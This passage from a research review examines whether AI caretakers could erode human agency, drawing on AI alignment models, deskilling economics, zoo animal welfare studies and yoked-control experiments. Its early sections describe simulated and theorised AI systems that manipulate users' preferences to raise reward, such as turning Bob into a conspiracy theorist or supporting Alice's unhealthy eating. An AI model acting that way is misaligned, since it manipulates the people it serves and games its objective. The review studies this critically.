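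Mitelut and colleagues then present several simulations, each with four options that are equally good on average. In the first, the options give 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with success rates of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. A simulated person picks among them at random for 10,000 steps while an AI watches and estimates how good each one is. It uses temporal-difference learning, which here means moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. The AI can't influence the person.

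Even so, it comes to rank some options above others by chance. Over ten runs, it ranked the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person was indifferent between them. One success with the rarest option raises its estimated value from near 0 to about 10, and the estimate then takes around 22 failures to fall to 1. A lower learning rate would reduce these swings, though Mitelut and colleagues say that biases appear with nearly any choice of settings.

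In another simulation, the person's values drift at random. Without an AI, she continues to choose all four options about equally often. When an AI is added, it recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single option almost exclusively.

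Random influences point in both directions and mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically shift a value by no more than about 100 times the size of one. Nudges towards the same option accumulate, so 10,000 of them would add up to 50 times the size of one random influence.

The person's total reward was also much higher with the AI than without it. Judged by reward alone, the AI would have looked like a success, even though she lost three of her four options. Giving the AI a fixed representation of her original values slowed this loss but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved her options better, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

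The simulations show that small, consistent nudges can narrow what a person wants. They don't show that an AI would choose to nudge, because the programmers built the nudge in. The simulated person also can't get bored, hear about other options from a friend or distrust the AI. She remains able to choose the other three options but no longer values them, so the simulations don't model a loss of capacity. They are also far too simple to support Mitelut and colleagues' claim that loss of agency is a "necessary" result of this kind of optimisation.

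They propose adding a separate term for agency to what the AI maximises. The AI would score each action by how much it expects the person to approve, plus the total value of the goals that the action leaves open to everyone it affects. Any goal whose value has fallen gets multiplied by a penalty factor, ζ.

Mitelut and colleagues introduce a penalty, ζ, so that big gains in some goals can't justify the complete loss of others. But the formula multiplies ζ by a goal's value, which is presumably zero when the goal is completely out of reach, so the penalty has no effect in the case it was meant for. Multiplying ζ by the size of the fall in value would fix this.

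They acknowledge several other limitations. Predicting how an action affects the goals of everyone it touches may be impossible in practice, so they suggest starting by checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The checks would slow AI down and limit what it can do. Their proposal also doesn't explain how to make an AI pursue the new objective faithfully. They accept that AI probably couldn't change basic drives such as hunger, but think most other goals can be changed.

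They also consider whether losing agency is bad at all, since people already give up some liberties to live safely together. They respond by asking who would have the right to make that trade for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all agency could ever be completely safe. Both questions are more about domination than wellbeing.

### When it pays to change what people want

Mitelut and colleagues assumed that the AI would influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI could have an incentive to do so. It modifies a standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's preferences can change over time and the AI's actions can help change them.

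In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her future requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

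In another example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The same would apply to a caretaker AI if a person disliked idleness at first but came to enjoy it.

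Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where an AI can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch if it can get a higher average reward afterwards than the best average it can get without switching. A short planning horizon removes that incentive but creates others. For example, an AI that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

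An AI that judged everything by what a person wanted at the start would hold her to preferences she might have outgrown, and could even make her miserable. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. One objective permits an action only if every version of the person would prefer its results to having no AI. That rules out converting Bob, but in several of their examples it also rules out doing anything. They point out that people manage to help friends whose preferences change, so acceptable behaviour may be possible without a perfect objective.

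*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work, arguing that defining success as satisfying people's expressed preferences does not distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to populations whose norms change.

All of this gives only limited support to the fourth step of the argument. The models show what would score best, but a real AI might learn to do something else. We also can't determine from them whether the later Alice is worse off, which is the same problem that adaptive preferences raise.

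### Who decides how much help to use

Alice's wants changed, but a person could also lose her skills while her wants stayed the same. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose use of AI raises her output but displaces practice. If u is the share of her work that uses AI, her skill S changes according to

dS/dt = κ[S_max(1 − u) − S],

where S_max is her full potential and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. Someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. If she stopped using AI, she would recover half of what she had lost in about 2.3 years at the value of κ they use.

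A fully informed worker might still accept a permanent loss, because AI raises her output straight away and her skill declines only later, so the early gains can outweigh the later losses. In the model's main example, where experts and novices benefit equally, she accepts the loss when the AI's own contribution is worth between 0.75 and 1.25 times her full skill. Below that range she doesn't use AI, and above it she comes out ahead even in the long run. A decline in someone's skills therefore doesn't show that using AI was a mistake.

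Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker is worse off over her whole career, by her own standards, than if she had never had AI. In their model this can happen if a manager decides how much she uses AI, but not if she decides for herself, because she could always choose not to use it. A manager who expects to stay three years might have the worker use AI for 26% of her work, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 14%.

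The trap can also arise when the manager is as patient as the worker but ignores what the worker's skill is worth to her outside the job, such as in side projects or in understanding things for herself. A caretaker AI that maximises measured welfare would be in the same position, since its measure leaves out this private value.

The reassuring result about free choice depends on foresight. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, instead assume that people simply rely on AI more when it has been doing better than they have. Skill θ and the share of tasks delegated p then change together:

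dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

Here Δ is how strongly skill decays with disuse, κ is how quickly people adjust their reliance, and θ_AI is the AI's skill. In the first equation, skill grows with practice and erodes with delegation. In the second, reliance grows whenever the AI's expected error on a task is smaller than the person's.

This system has two stable outcomes, and where the person starts determines which one she reaches. She either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or loses her skill and delegates everything. With Δ at 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, a person who starts out as skilled as the AI will become fully dependent if she initially delegates more than a third of her tasks. If she and the AI are both at 0.8, the threshold falls to one ninth. Better AI therefore makes dependence more likely, even though nobody in the model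 has bad incentives.

This model assumes that, without AI, everyone eventually reaches perfect skill and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Because of this assumption, short-term gains from AI always turn into long-term losses for people who start out worse than the AI. The assumption is false for many tasks, such as long division, where practice doesn't make people better than a calculator.

Models like these also tend to assume that people learn little from using AI. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), for example, the simulated learning rate is far lower with AI than without it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model excludes AI that builds skill and ignores new skills that people might learn by using AI. Huang and Vishnoi tested a version in which people learn from the AI's work. The outcome in which people depend on AI still occurred, though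 they kept some skill.

Partial solutions look possible even under pessimistic assumptions. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), simulated people working with a very capable AI kept 16% of their full capability. They kept 31% with one AI-free day in five and 53% with two.

### When the argument fails

A long planning horizon could stop a caretaker AI from taking over, but only if the loss of skill eventually lowers the measure. The woman's measure stays at 0.95 forever, so an AI that planned a century ahead would behave just like one that planned a week ahead. If the AI sometimes broke down, a long horizon would give it a reason to keep her in practice. But a long horizon also gives an AI more time to benefit from changing what people want, as in Bob's case.

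The argument also fails if the measure gives agency roughly the right weight. With w at 0.3, an AI that maximised her true wellbeing would leave the paperwork to her and check it. Some researchers have proposed rewarding AI for people's empowerment, meaning how much their actions can influence their future. Asking users may not be enough, since they sometimes give higher ratings to conversations that risk disempowering them. Any new measure would also become a target. An AI that earned points for her achievements could hand her trivial tasks and praise her for completing them.

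Some skills aren't worth keeping. If she doesn't care about doing her own paperwork, w is close to zero, and her lost skill matters only when the AI is unavailable. Even after ten years, she would be better off with the AI unless it was unavailable more than about 17% of the time. Caosun and Aral give data entry as an example of work that is better to automate completely. The worry is much stronger for skills that people enjoy, that help them learn other things, or that they need in order to notice when the AI is wrong.

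Finally, people might choose to keep the tasks they care about. This is probably the most important condition, because most people can currently refuse an AI's help. It fails if they don't foresee losing their skills, if an employer decides for them, or if the AI changes what they want.

Free and well-informed choices could still cause a collective loss. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who add a little to shared knowledge when they make the effort to learn things for themselves. If AI gives them good enough personal advice, they may stop making that effort, and the shared knowledge can eventually vanish. Beyond some point, more accurate advice can make people worse off.

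*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself, and that nobody has measured how readily people would give up the effort. The first objection is strong, because an AI that added to shared knowledge could replace what people stopped contributing, though it would not restore their own ability to work things out.

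## Observations of captive animals: repetitive behaviour, breeding and survival

Zoos, farms and pet owners supply food, shelter and veterinary care to thousands of species, and some species fare much better than others. Red foxes show little repetitive behaviour in captivity and lose a smaller share of their cubs in zoos than in the wild. Polar bears receive the same kinds of care, but those that pace typically do so for about half the time that researchers watch them. Anything the struggling species have in common may be a clue to what good provision leaves out. Most of this evidence bears on felt harm, since pacing and failed breeding are signs, though imperfect ones, of how an animal feels.

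### Carnivores that roam

In 2003 the biologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared 33 species of captive carnivore, treating each species as one data point, to find which features of its life in the wild predicted stereotypy or infant deaths. *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) describes their findings. Stereotypy was worse in species that travel far each day, and in species that are both large and wide-ranging. Infant deaths were more common in species that travel far, have large home ranges or defend territories. No aspect of how a species finds food seemed to matter, although people had long explained pacing as frustrated hunting.

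*Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* cites Clubb and Mason's finding that captive tigers paced for 16.4% of observed time on average and lost 32% of their infants. No zoo can provide nearly as much space as such animals use in the wild. Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure is a millionth the size of the bear's minimum home range.

Kroshko and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data and stricter standards, which left 23 species. Wide-ranging species still paced more, regardless of body size, but the analysis no longer found a link between wide ranging and infant deaths. Species that chase their prey over long distances also paced more, which again gave some support to the hunting explanation.

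Species with large ranges differ from other species in many ways, and Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, set out to test twelve of them. The best predictor was a ratio that compares how far a species travels in a day with the distance around its yearly range, treated as a circle:

ratio = d / (2√(πA))

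Here d is the daily distance and A is the area of the range. A red fox scores 1.17, so each day it travels farther than the distance around its range. A giant panda, which scores 0.04, uses a small part of its range for a while and then moves on, for instance when the protein in the bamboo changes.

Across 19 species, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in time spent pacing, or 44% without the polar bear, which is an extreme case. Range size alone explained 18%. If two species have equal ranges, the one that travels further each day has the higher ratio and should therefore pace less, whereas it should pace more if pacing came simply from a lack of exercise.

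Bandeli and colleagues point out that a roaming animal has to decide when to leave, which way to go and where to settle. Pacing might be a frustrated attempt to relocate, in which case these animals lack control. But they might instead lack novelty or mental challenge, and nobody has yet established which remedy works best. Keepers who rotate animals between enclosures on a timetable give them novelty without control, and a caretaker AI could do the same for its user with surprise trips. If the bears lacked only novelty, their pacing would be no evidence that losing agency does harm.

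Some of the study's other conclusions go further than its data. Bandeli and colleagues say that neither more space nor more opportunities to hunt will solve the root problem, but they inferred this from how species live in the wild, without comparing enclosures of different sizes. They also dropped reliance on hunting from the analysis because it didn't correlate with range size, so they never tested whether it predicts pacing on its own. The link between roaming and the deaths of young animals is also fragile. The ratio was the only one of eight features they tested that predicted those deaths, and it explained just 16% of the variation when the polar bear was excluded.

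### Large-brained parrots

About half the world's parrots live in captivity, most of them as pets. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021), in *Nature calls*, surveyed the owners of 1,378 pet parrots from 50 species. (Their lead author is not the Mellor of the Five Domains Model.) They predicted either that clever species might suffer more from monotony, or that their flexibility might help them adjust, as it helps large-brained birds settle in new places in the wild.

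The first prediction had more support, as species with large brains for their body size had more stereotypy. Relative brain size explained 26% of the variation between species in repetitive mouth movements such as biting the cage bars, and 19% of the variation in whole-body movements such as pacing. Mellor and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence that intelligence can make captivity worse for an animal. They list exploration, learning and agency as things these birds may lack, but their data can't separate the effects of the three.

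The result also rests on one measure of intelligence. The number of new feeding techniques that birdwatchers have reported for each species, arguably a more direct sign of problem-solving, predicted nothing. Kroshko and colleagues did not find brain volume to be a risk factor in carnivores either. A trend across 50 parrot species is also a poor guide to people, who have larger brains but can read, complain and move house.

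Feather plucking and chewing, by contrast, were more common in species whose wild food needs a lot of handling, such as nuts and insects, and this explained 16% of the variation. Birds fed pellets may still want to handle their food, and may pluck and chew their own feathers instead. They would then closely resemble stabled horses that get their nutrients without grazing. Alternatively, the pellets may lack some nutrient or fibre that the birds try to get by eating feathers. In that case, a better pellet would solve the problem even if the birds still had nothing to do.

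### What stereotypy can and cannot show

Georgia Mason and Naomi Latham reviewed whether stereotypy, repetitive behaviour such as pacing, is a reliable sign of poor welfare. *Assessment of Welfare in Zoo Animals* (Wolfensohn, Shotton and colleagues, 2018) cites Mason and Latham's estimate that 82% of wild carnivores in zoos show stereotypy. The true figure may be lower, because researchers tend to study animals that already pace. For this reason, Kroshko and colleagues did not estimate how common stereotypy is, and measured only how much time the affected animals spent on it.

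Mason and Latham found that conditions that produce stereotypy, the repetition of a movement, are usually worse than conditions that don't. But within the same poor environment, animals that perform it may fare better than those that don't. The repetition may give them some of the stimulation or relief that their surroundings don't provide, as a sort of "do it yourself enrichment". *Changes in Stereotypies* similarly says that confined sows that become apathetic and unresponsive may well be worse off than those that bite the bars.

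A keeper could use pacing to compare welfare at two zoos and be roughly right, but could rank two lionesses in the same enclosure in the wrong order. Mellor and colleagues describe stereotypy as a specific but not a sensitive sign of poor welfare. It reliably indicates bad conditions at some point in an animal's life, but its absence doesn't show that all is well. An inactive animal may be resting, bored or close to despair, and a keeper needs other tests to tell which. An AI system that watched its users only for signs of agitation would likewise miss those who were unhappy but inactive.

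Stereotypy can also outlast its cause. *Changes in Stereotypies* reports that a sow may start biting the bars to try to escape and pressing the drinker to try to control when food comes, but both behaviours soon lose their connection with those aims. Naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, interrupts stereotypies while they are developing but not once they are old. Bandeli and colleagues report that established pacing is hard to eliminate without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac), and that the usual feeding enrichment reduces it by only about half on average. Some of the pacing in good zoos may therefore result from earlier bad housing.

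Letting the animals choose doesn't fully solve this problem. Voles with stereotypies preferred barren cages to enriched ones, possibly because an empty cage is easier to pace in. This looks like an animal version of adaptive preferences.

There is also some evidence that captivity reduces animals' abilities. Kroshko and colleagues note that animals raised in captivity often have smaller brains and learn less well than wild-caught animals of the same species. Animals bred in captivity also often fare badly after release, when human care ends. But many of them never learned to feed themselves in the wild, so they did not lose that skill. They are more like a child who grows up with a caretaker AI than an adult who hands over tasks she once did herself.

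### Why captive animals fail to breed

Breeding problems are common but far from universal. About 75% of African wild dogs born in zoos die before adulthood, and black-footed cats often stop having fertile cycles, but brown bears, mink and cockatiels breed readily in captivity. Researchers have proposed several causes for these problems, only some of which involve agency.

Among possible causes of poor breeding, stress best fits the worry about provision, because it can reduce fertility, increase stillbirths and make mothers neglect their young. Diet can have much the same effects. In a longer draft of their study *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, Clubb and colleagues found that females in zoos bred much less than elephants elsewhere and stopped breeding earlier. They proposed chronic stress and obesity as explanations, since zoo elephants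 were also fatter. Either could account for most of the findings, so they suggested testing the animals for stress hormones and for signs of obesity's effects, such as poor glucose tolerance, to tell the two apart.

Captive animals may also breed poorly because their partners are unsuitable. A zoo may have only one or two potential mates for an animal, which may reject them. Mellor and colleagues examined hatching records for 115 parrot species and found that species with fewer captive pairs tended to hatch fewer chicks relative to their natural fertility. A shortage of compatible mates would produce this pattern, but so would inbreeding, and the number of pairs explained only 8% of the variation in hatching. Brain size, which predicted stereotypy well, didn't predict hatching. Experiments with giant pandas and mink have tested the effect of partner choice more directly.

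Early rearing also affects survival. Among adult Asian elephants in zoos, those born there die younger than those brought from the wild. The wild-born females arrived at a median age of about three, so whatever harms the zoo-born elephants must act before birth or in the first few years. Early experience may also affect breeding, since a parrot that grows up without others of its kind may never learn to treat them as mates.

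*What Do Population-Level Welfare Indices Suggest About the Well-Being of Zoo Elephants?* (Mason and Veasey, 2010) acknowledges that most such measures also respond to things unrelated to wellbeing. The same caution applies when animals breed well, since a species that breeds readily in captivity may be thriving or may be one that breeds even in poor conditions. Farmers breed mink successfully in small cages, and *Changes in Stereotypies* cites studies in which female mink with more stereotypy had more young. In another study, males with more stereotypy had less success at mating.

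### Longer lives

Survival is the strongest evidence in favour of provision. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. The animals lived longer in zoos in 84% of cases, including every carnivore in the study. Short-lived species gained most, because zoos protect them from the predators, hunger and disease that kill many of them in the wild. Long-lived species gained less, and a few did slightly worse. The study measured the age by which 90% of animals that reached their first birthday had died, so it doesn't count deaths in the first year.

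Even polar bears live longer in zoos than in the wild. Tidière, Colchero and colleagues (2023), in *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, analysed records of 8,864 polar bears, seals, sea lions and dolphins. Those in zoos now live between 1.65 and 3.55 times as long as their wild counterparts, counting from age one. An AI caretaker that maximised lifespan would rate the polar bears' care as very successful, regardless of how they spent their days.

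The records are less clear about cub survival. Tidière and colleagues put first-year deaths since 2005 at 8% to 26% across the four species, while Bandeli and colleagues give 51.7% for polar bears born between 2010 and 2019. The figures probably differ partly because Tidière and colleagues excluded animals of unrecorded sex, most of which had died in their first year.

Elephants were long the main counterexample to the claim that zoos lengthen lives. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared females in European zoos with those in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and the Burmese timber industry. African elephants born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, against 56 in Amboseli excluding deaths caused by people, or about 36 including them. The zoo figure is uncertain, and the researchers couldn't calculate an upper limit for it. For Asian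 elephants born in captivity, the median was 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the timber industry. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised her risk of death for about four years.

The timber elephants are also captive and work under human direction, so freedom from human control can't explain why they lived longer than zoo elephants. But they forage in the forest, get more exercise and are less fat, and any of these might explain the difference.

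Survival in zoos has since improved. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* found that adult zoo elephants of both species have lived longer since 1910, and that their survival is now better than in some populations outside zoos and worse than in others. ZSL (2026), the London zoological society that runs two zoos, led a study of over 3,000 elephants. It reports that life expectancy in zoos rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024, and now matches or exceeds that of the Amboseli and timber elephants. A 21% gain couldn't have closed the gap that Clubb and colleagues reported, so the two studies must differ in how they compare the populations as well as in the years they cover.

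Born Free, which campaigns against keeping elephants in zoos, objects in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the new study goes back more than sixty years. That isn't a strong objection, because the comparison with elephants outside zoos uses the recent period. ZSL's researchers say that lifespan is only one part of welfare. They link the gains to larger and more varied habitats, better social groups, richer diets and better medicine. *ZIMS in Research*, an account of the same study by Species360, which holds the records, adds softer floors, which reduce foot and joint problems. Zoos changed all these things over the same decades, so nobody can say whether giving elephants more choice contributed, or how much.

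Captive animals can live longer than wild ones and still be less healthy. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that male king penguins in zoos had a median survival age of 20.7 years, against 13.5 in the wild. Yet chemical marks on their DNA made them look between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age. The researchers suggest that steady food and little exercise speed up ageing, while safety and medical care keep frail birds alive. They compare this with modern Western life. Faster ageing is a real harm of being looked after, but more exercise and a stricter diet might prevent it without giving the penguins any say over their lives.

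### Calhoun's mouse colony

People who argue that abundance is bad for us often cite a mouse experiment by John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In 1968 he put four pairs of mice in a walled pen about 2.6 metres square, with plentiful food, water and nest boxes and no predators. As he reported in *Death Squared* (1973), the population doubled roughly every 55 days at first and peaked at 2,200. By then many males had stopped competing for mates or territory, and mothers were abandoning or attacking their young. Some males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. After about day 600 no newborn survived, and the colony was heading for extinction.

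The first few hundred of Calhoun's mice bred quickly with the same food and water as the later ones, which suggests that easy living did not cause the collapse. Crowding, however, increased to more than 300 mice per square metre of floor, though nest boxes on the walls gave them some extra room. Young wild mice that can't find a place in the group can leave, but Calhoun's mice had to stay. He blamed the collapse on too many animals competing for too few social roles. Inbreeding may also have contributed, since the colony had only eight founders.

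Calhoun also reported that some of the later mice still hardly bred after researchers moved them to uncrowded pens. This suggests that growing up in the crowd had done lasting damage, which fits what happens when other animals have a bad start in life. We can learn very little from it about the effects of providing for the mice's needs. A fair test would compare the colony with a second one that had the same number of mice in the same space but had to work for food.

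### Space, company and diet

*What behavior is important behavior?* (2025) combined 104 records of how wild and zoo animals spend their time. Abnormal behaviour was consistently highest in zoos, and foraging and reproductive behaviour were the most often reduced, though many of the estimates were very uncertain. An animal that forages less has lost an activity it directs itself, but it has usually also lost exercise, variety and its natural diet, so comparing zoo and wild animals can't isolate the effect of control.

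Comparing captive species removes part of this problem, because all of them receive food and shelter from people. Kroshko and colleagues also recorded enclosure size, diet, company, hiding places and feeding enrichment, to correct for any that varied with a species' natural habits. Mellor and colleagues did the same with conditions in parrots' homes. They also found that species that naturally feed in larger flocks had no more stereotypy than others. This is some evidence that loneliness isn't the main cause in parrots, although flock size is a crude measure of how much a bird needs company.

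None of these studies measured how much an individual animal could control. The closest measure is probably the availability of cover, which lets an animal hide from visitors. Without a direct measure of control, agency would remain one of several possible explanations, along with novelty and mental challenge, even after a perfect correction for space, company and diet. Separating these explanations requires controlled experiments, such as yoked designs.

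## Animal experiments that vary control while provision stays the same

In a yoked experiment, only one of two animals controls the events that both receive. For example, one rat might have a lever that delivers food, while a second rat in an identical cage has a lever that does nothing. Whenever the first rat presses its lever, both get a pellet. Researchers often add a third group that receives none of the events. If the first rat is later calmer than the second, comparing both with the third group helps show whether having control helped the first rat or lacking it harmed the second.

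Control has an exact meaning in these experiments. According to Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, an animal can control an outcome if its actions change how likely the outcome is:

P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

The first rat gets a pellet whenever it presses and never otherwise, while the second, yoked rat is equally likely to get one whether or not it presses. The yoked rat's situation is fairly close to that of a person whose AI caretaker met every need before they asked, since dinner would arrive whatever the person did.

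The rat that controls the food gets it when it wants it, while the yoked rat may be asleep when its pellet drops. So the yoked rat gets the same food at worse times, which could harm it even if lack of control didn't. A good caretaker AI would avoid this problem by bringing dinner when the person was hungry. To rule out timing as the explanation, researchers would have to deliver each pellet just as the yoked rat began to want one, which ordinary yoking can't do.

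### Rats and monkeys with working levers

In *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats*, Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973) let young rats operate their own food, water and lighting. Yoked rats received the same things but could not control them. The rats with control were later less emotional in an open-field test, in which researchers put a rat in an unfamiliar arena and record behavior such as movement and defecation. This suggests that control made the rats less fearful, so the experiment is relevant to felt harm.

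A similar experiment had less consistent results. In a master's thesis, *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, Vasiljkovich (1971) divided 24 rats into four groups that spent 20, 30, 40 or 50 days in the experimental cages. In each group, three rats had working levers for food and water and three were yoked to them. The rats with control were less emotional than the yoked rats after 20 and 50 days, no different after 30, and more emotional after 40. Vasiljkovich suspected that unused cages had spoiled the 30-day result and building noise the 40-day one. With only three rats on each side, chance could also have produced the pattern.

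Vasiljkovich also tested the rats on a series of maze problems. The two groups did equally well, so the thesis provides no evidence that lack of control reduced their ability to solve problems. The rats with levers weighed more when they left the experimental cages, but the difference disappeared once all the rats had unlimited food.

Monkeys are a closer comparison for people. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four from their second month. Two groups had devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had devices that didn't work, but received the same things whenever a monkey in the partner group operated its device. The fifth group lived in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

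Tests began when the monkeys were at least six months old. The monkeys with control were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys, and they explored an unfamiliar playroom more. The two groups reacted similarly to separation from their companions, except when they could actively do something to cope, in which case the monkeys with control seemed to cope better.

On most measures, the yoked monkeys were no different from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues concluded that control had helped the monkeys that had it, and that months of treats they couldn't control had not harmed the yoked monkeys. This supports only part of the worry about caretakers, because unearned treats didn't make the monkeys bolder, as earned treats did, but didn't make them more fearful either. The yoked monkeys also never had control to lose, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone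 who already enjoys the benefits of control would lose them by handing everything to an AI.

The effective sample was also smaller than the number of monkeys, because infants that live together affect one another. One bold monkey could have emboldened its three companions. With only two groups in each condition, a couple of unusual infants might have produced much of the difference.

Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, ran a similar experiment with 12 infant rhesus monkeys. For 12 weeks, some could get treats by pressing a lever, while others received treats regardless of what they did. At five months old, all visited an unfamiliar place, both in a group and alone. The monkeys that had controlled their treats were more active there and had a smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol,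 but only when alone.

Perhaps having companions calmed all the monkeys so much that earlier control made no further difference. If so, company may make up for some of the harm of lacking control, including for people who use an AI but keep their friends. Roma and colleagues also found that the monkeys that pressed levers most were the most active in the new place and had the smallest cortisol response, but this may only be because confident monkeys press levers more.

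Control can also affect behaviour while the animal has it. *Choice and control for animals in captivity* (Kurtycz, 2015) describes an experiment in which laboratory marmosets could turn their cage light on or off. They became calmer, even compared with a yoked group that had the same lighting. Timing is a plausible alternative explanation, because a yoked marmoset might lose its light in the middle of a meal.

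### Learned helplessness and its revision

The best-known yoked experiments used electric shocks. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks of the same length but could not end them, and a third group received none. The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs from the second group failed to learn this, while the other two groups learned it well.

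Dogs that had first learned to end shocks were protected from the effects of later shocks they couldn't end. The researchers called this immunization.

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed how uncontrollable events affect motivation, thought and emotion. They theorized that animals exposed to such events learned that nothing they did made a difference, and expected the same in new situations. Baratta and colleagues recall that the theory's originators made the same prediction about good things. If an animal received food whatever it did, it should later be worse at learning to get food for itself. If the prediction held, it would directly support the lost-capacity claim, because a caretaker could make people helpless by being generous.

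In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in the light of research on rats' brains. They now think that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that what an animal learns is that it *does* have control. The mechanism works roughly like this:

1. A series of shocks excites cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, whether or not the rat can stop the shocks.
2. If the rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects the connection.
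3. The prefrontal cortex then quiets the brainstem cells.
4. If it doesn't, the cells become oversensitive for a few days, and the rat is fearful and slow to escape.

The last step explains why helplessness in these experiments lasts only two or three days. This had puzzled researchers, because it would be odd if the animal had learned a general lesson about powerlessness.

Baratta and colleagues describe two experiments that support the new theory. In one, researchers switched off part of the prefrontal cortex while rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later behaved as if they had had no control. In the other, researchers stimulated the same region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, and those rats later escaped well. So actual control was neither sufficient nor necessary for protection, which depended on activity in that region. *Is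 Learned Helplessness Learned* supports the revision's use of neuroscience to test a psychological theory, but argues that the evidence for the new theory is still insufficient.

If the revision is right, the shock experiments give little reason to think that a comfortable life makes people helpless. Someone whose dinner always arrives isn't going through a prolonged bad event, so nothing would set off the passive reaction. The results from the infant monkeys fit this account, since those given treats they couldn't control were mostly no different from those in standard cages.

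But the same research suggests that a caretaker could also reduce people's ability to cope by depriving them of experiences of control. Early control gives rats lasting protection. Rats that could end shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, in adulthood. The protection also extends to other kinds of trouble. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier didn't show the usual effects of defeat by another rat, even though the defeat took place on a different floor of the building with different experimenters.

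Control also seems to make animals try harder. In another experiment, rats competed for the one warm spot on a cold cage floor. Rats that had been able to control the shocks they received a week earlier pushed their rivals away more and held the spot for longer. Rats that had received uncontrollable shocks did no worse than rats that had received none, so the difference came from the rats with control trying harder.

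This protection seems to require something unpleasant to control. When researchers stimulated rats' prefrontal cortex without shocking them, the rats gained no protection. Baratta and colleagues infer that immunization may be impossible for a person who experiences only positive events. If so, a caretaker AI that removed every difficulty could leave someone poorly prepared for the first one it couldn't remove, such as a death in the family. This extrapolates from rats given electric shocks, and it applies most clearly to people who grow up with a caretaker. An adult who has already dealt with many difficulties might keep her protection.

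Control also doesn't reduce every effect of stress. Shocked rats lose some of their preference for sugar water, run less on their wheels, and show the same rise in stress hormones whether or not they could end the shocks. Control may limit the hormone response in monkeys, however. Englund and Cronin cite a study in which monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had cortisol levels like those of monkeys that heard no noise.

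Nearly all the early research on control used male rats, and the results in females are different. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* (2026), which used both sexes, each shocked rat received 100 tail shocks, about one a minute. A quarter turn of the wheel was enough to end the first shocks. Females learn to end the shocks as well as males do, but Baratta and colleagues report that doing so doesn't protect them.

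Control seems to protect male rats but not females because they learn the task differently. Males use a goal-directed brain system that tracks whether an action causes a result, while females in this task mostly use a habit system that doesn't. When researchers gave females a drug that shifted them to the goal-directed system, control protected them too. To benefit from control, an animal may need to track the effects of its actions. If people are similar, someone who approves each of her AI's suggestions out of habit may get little benefit from having the final say.

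### Mates for pandas and mink

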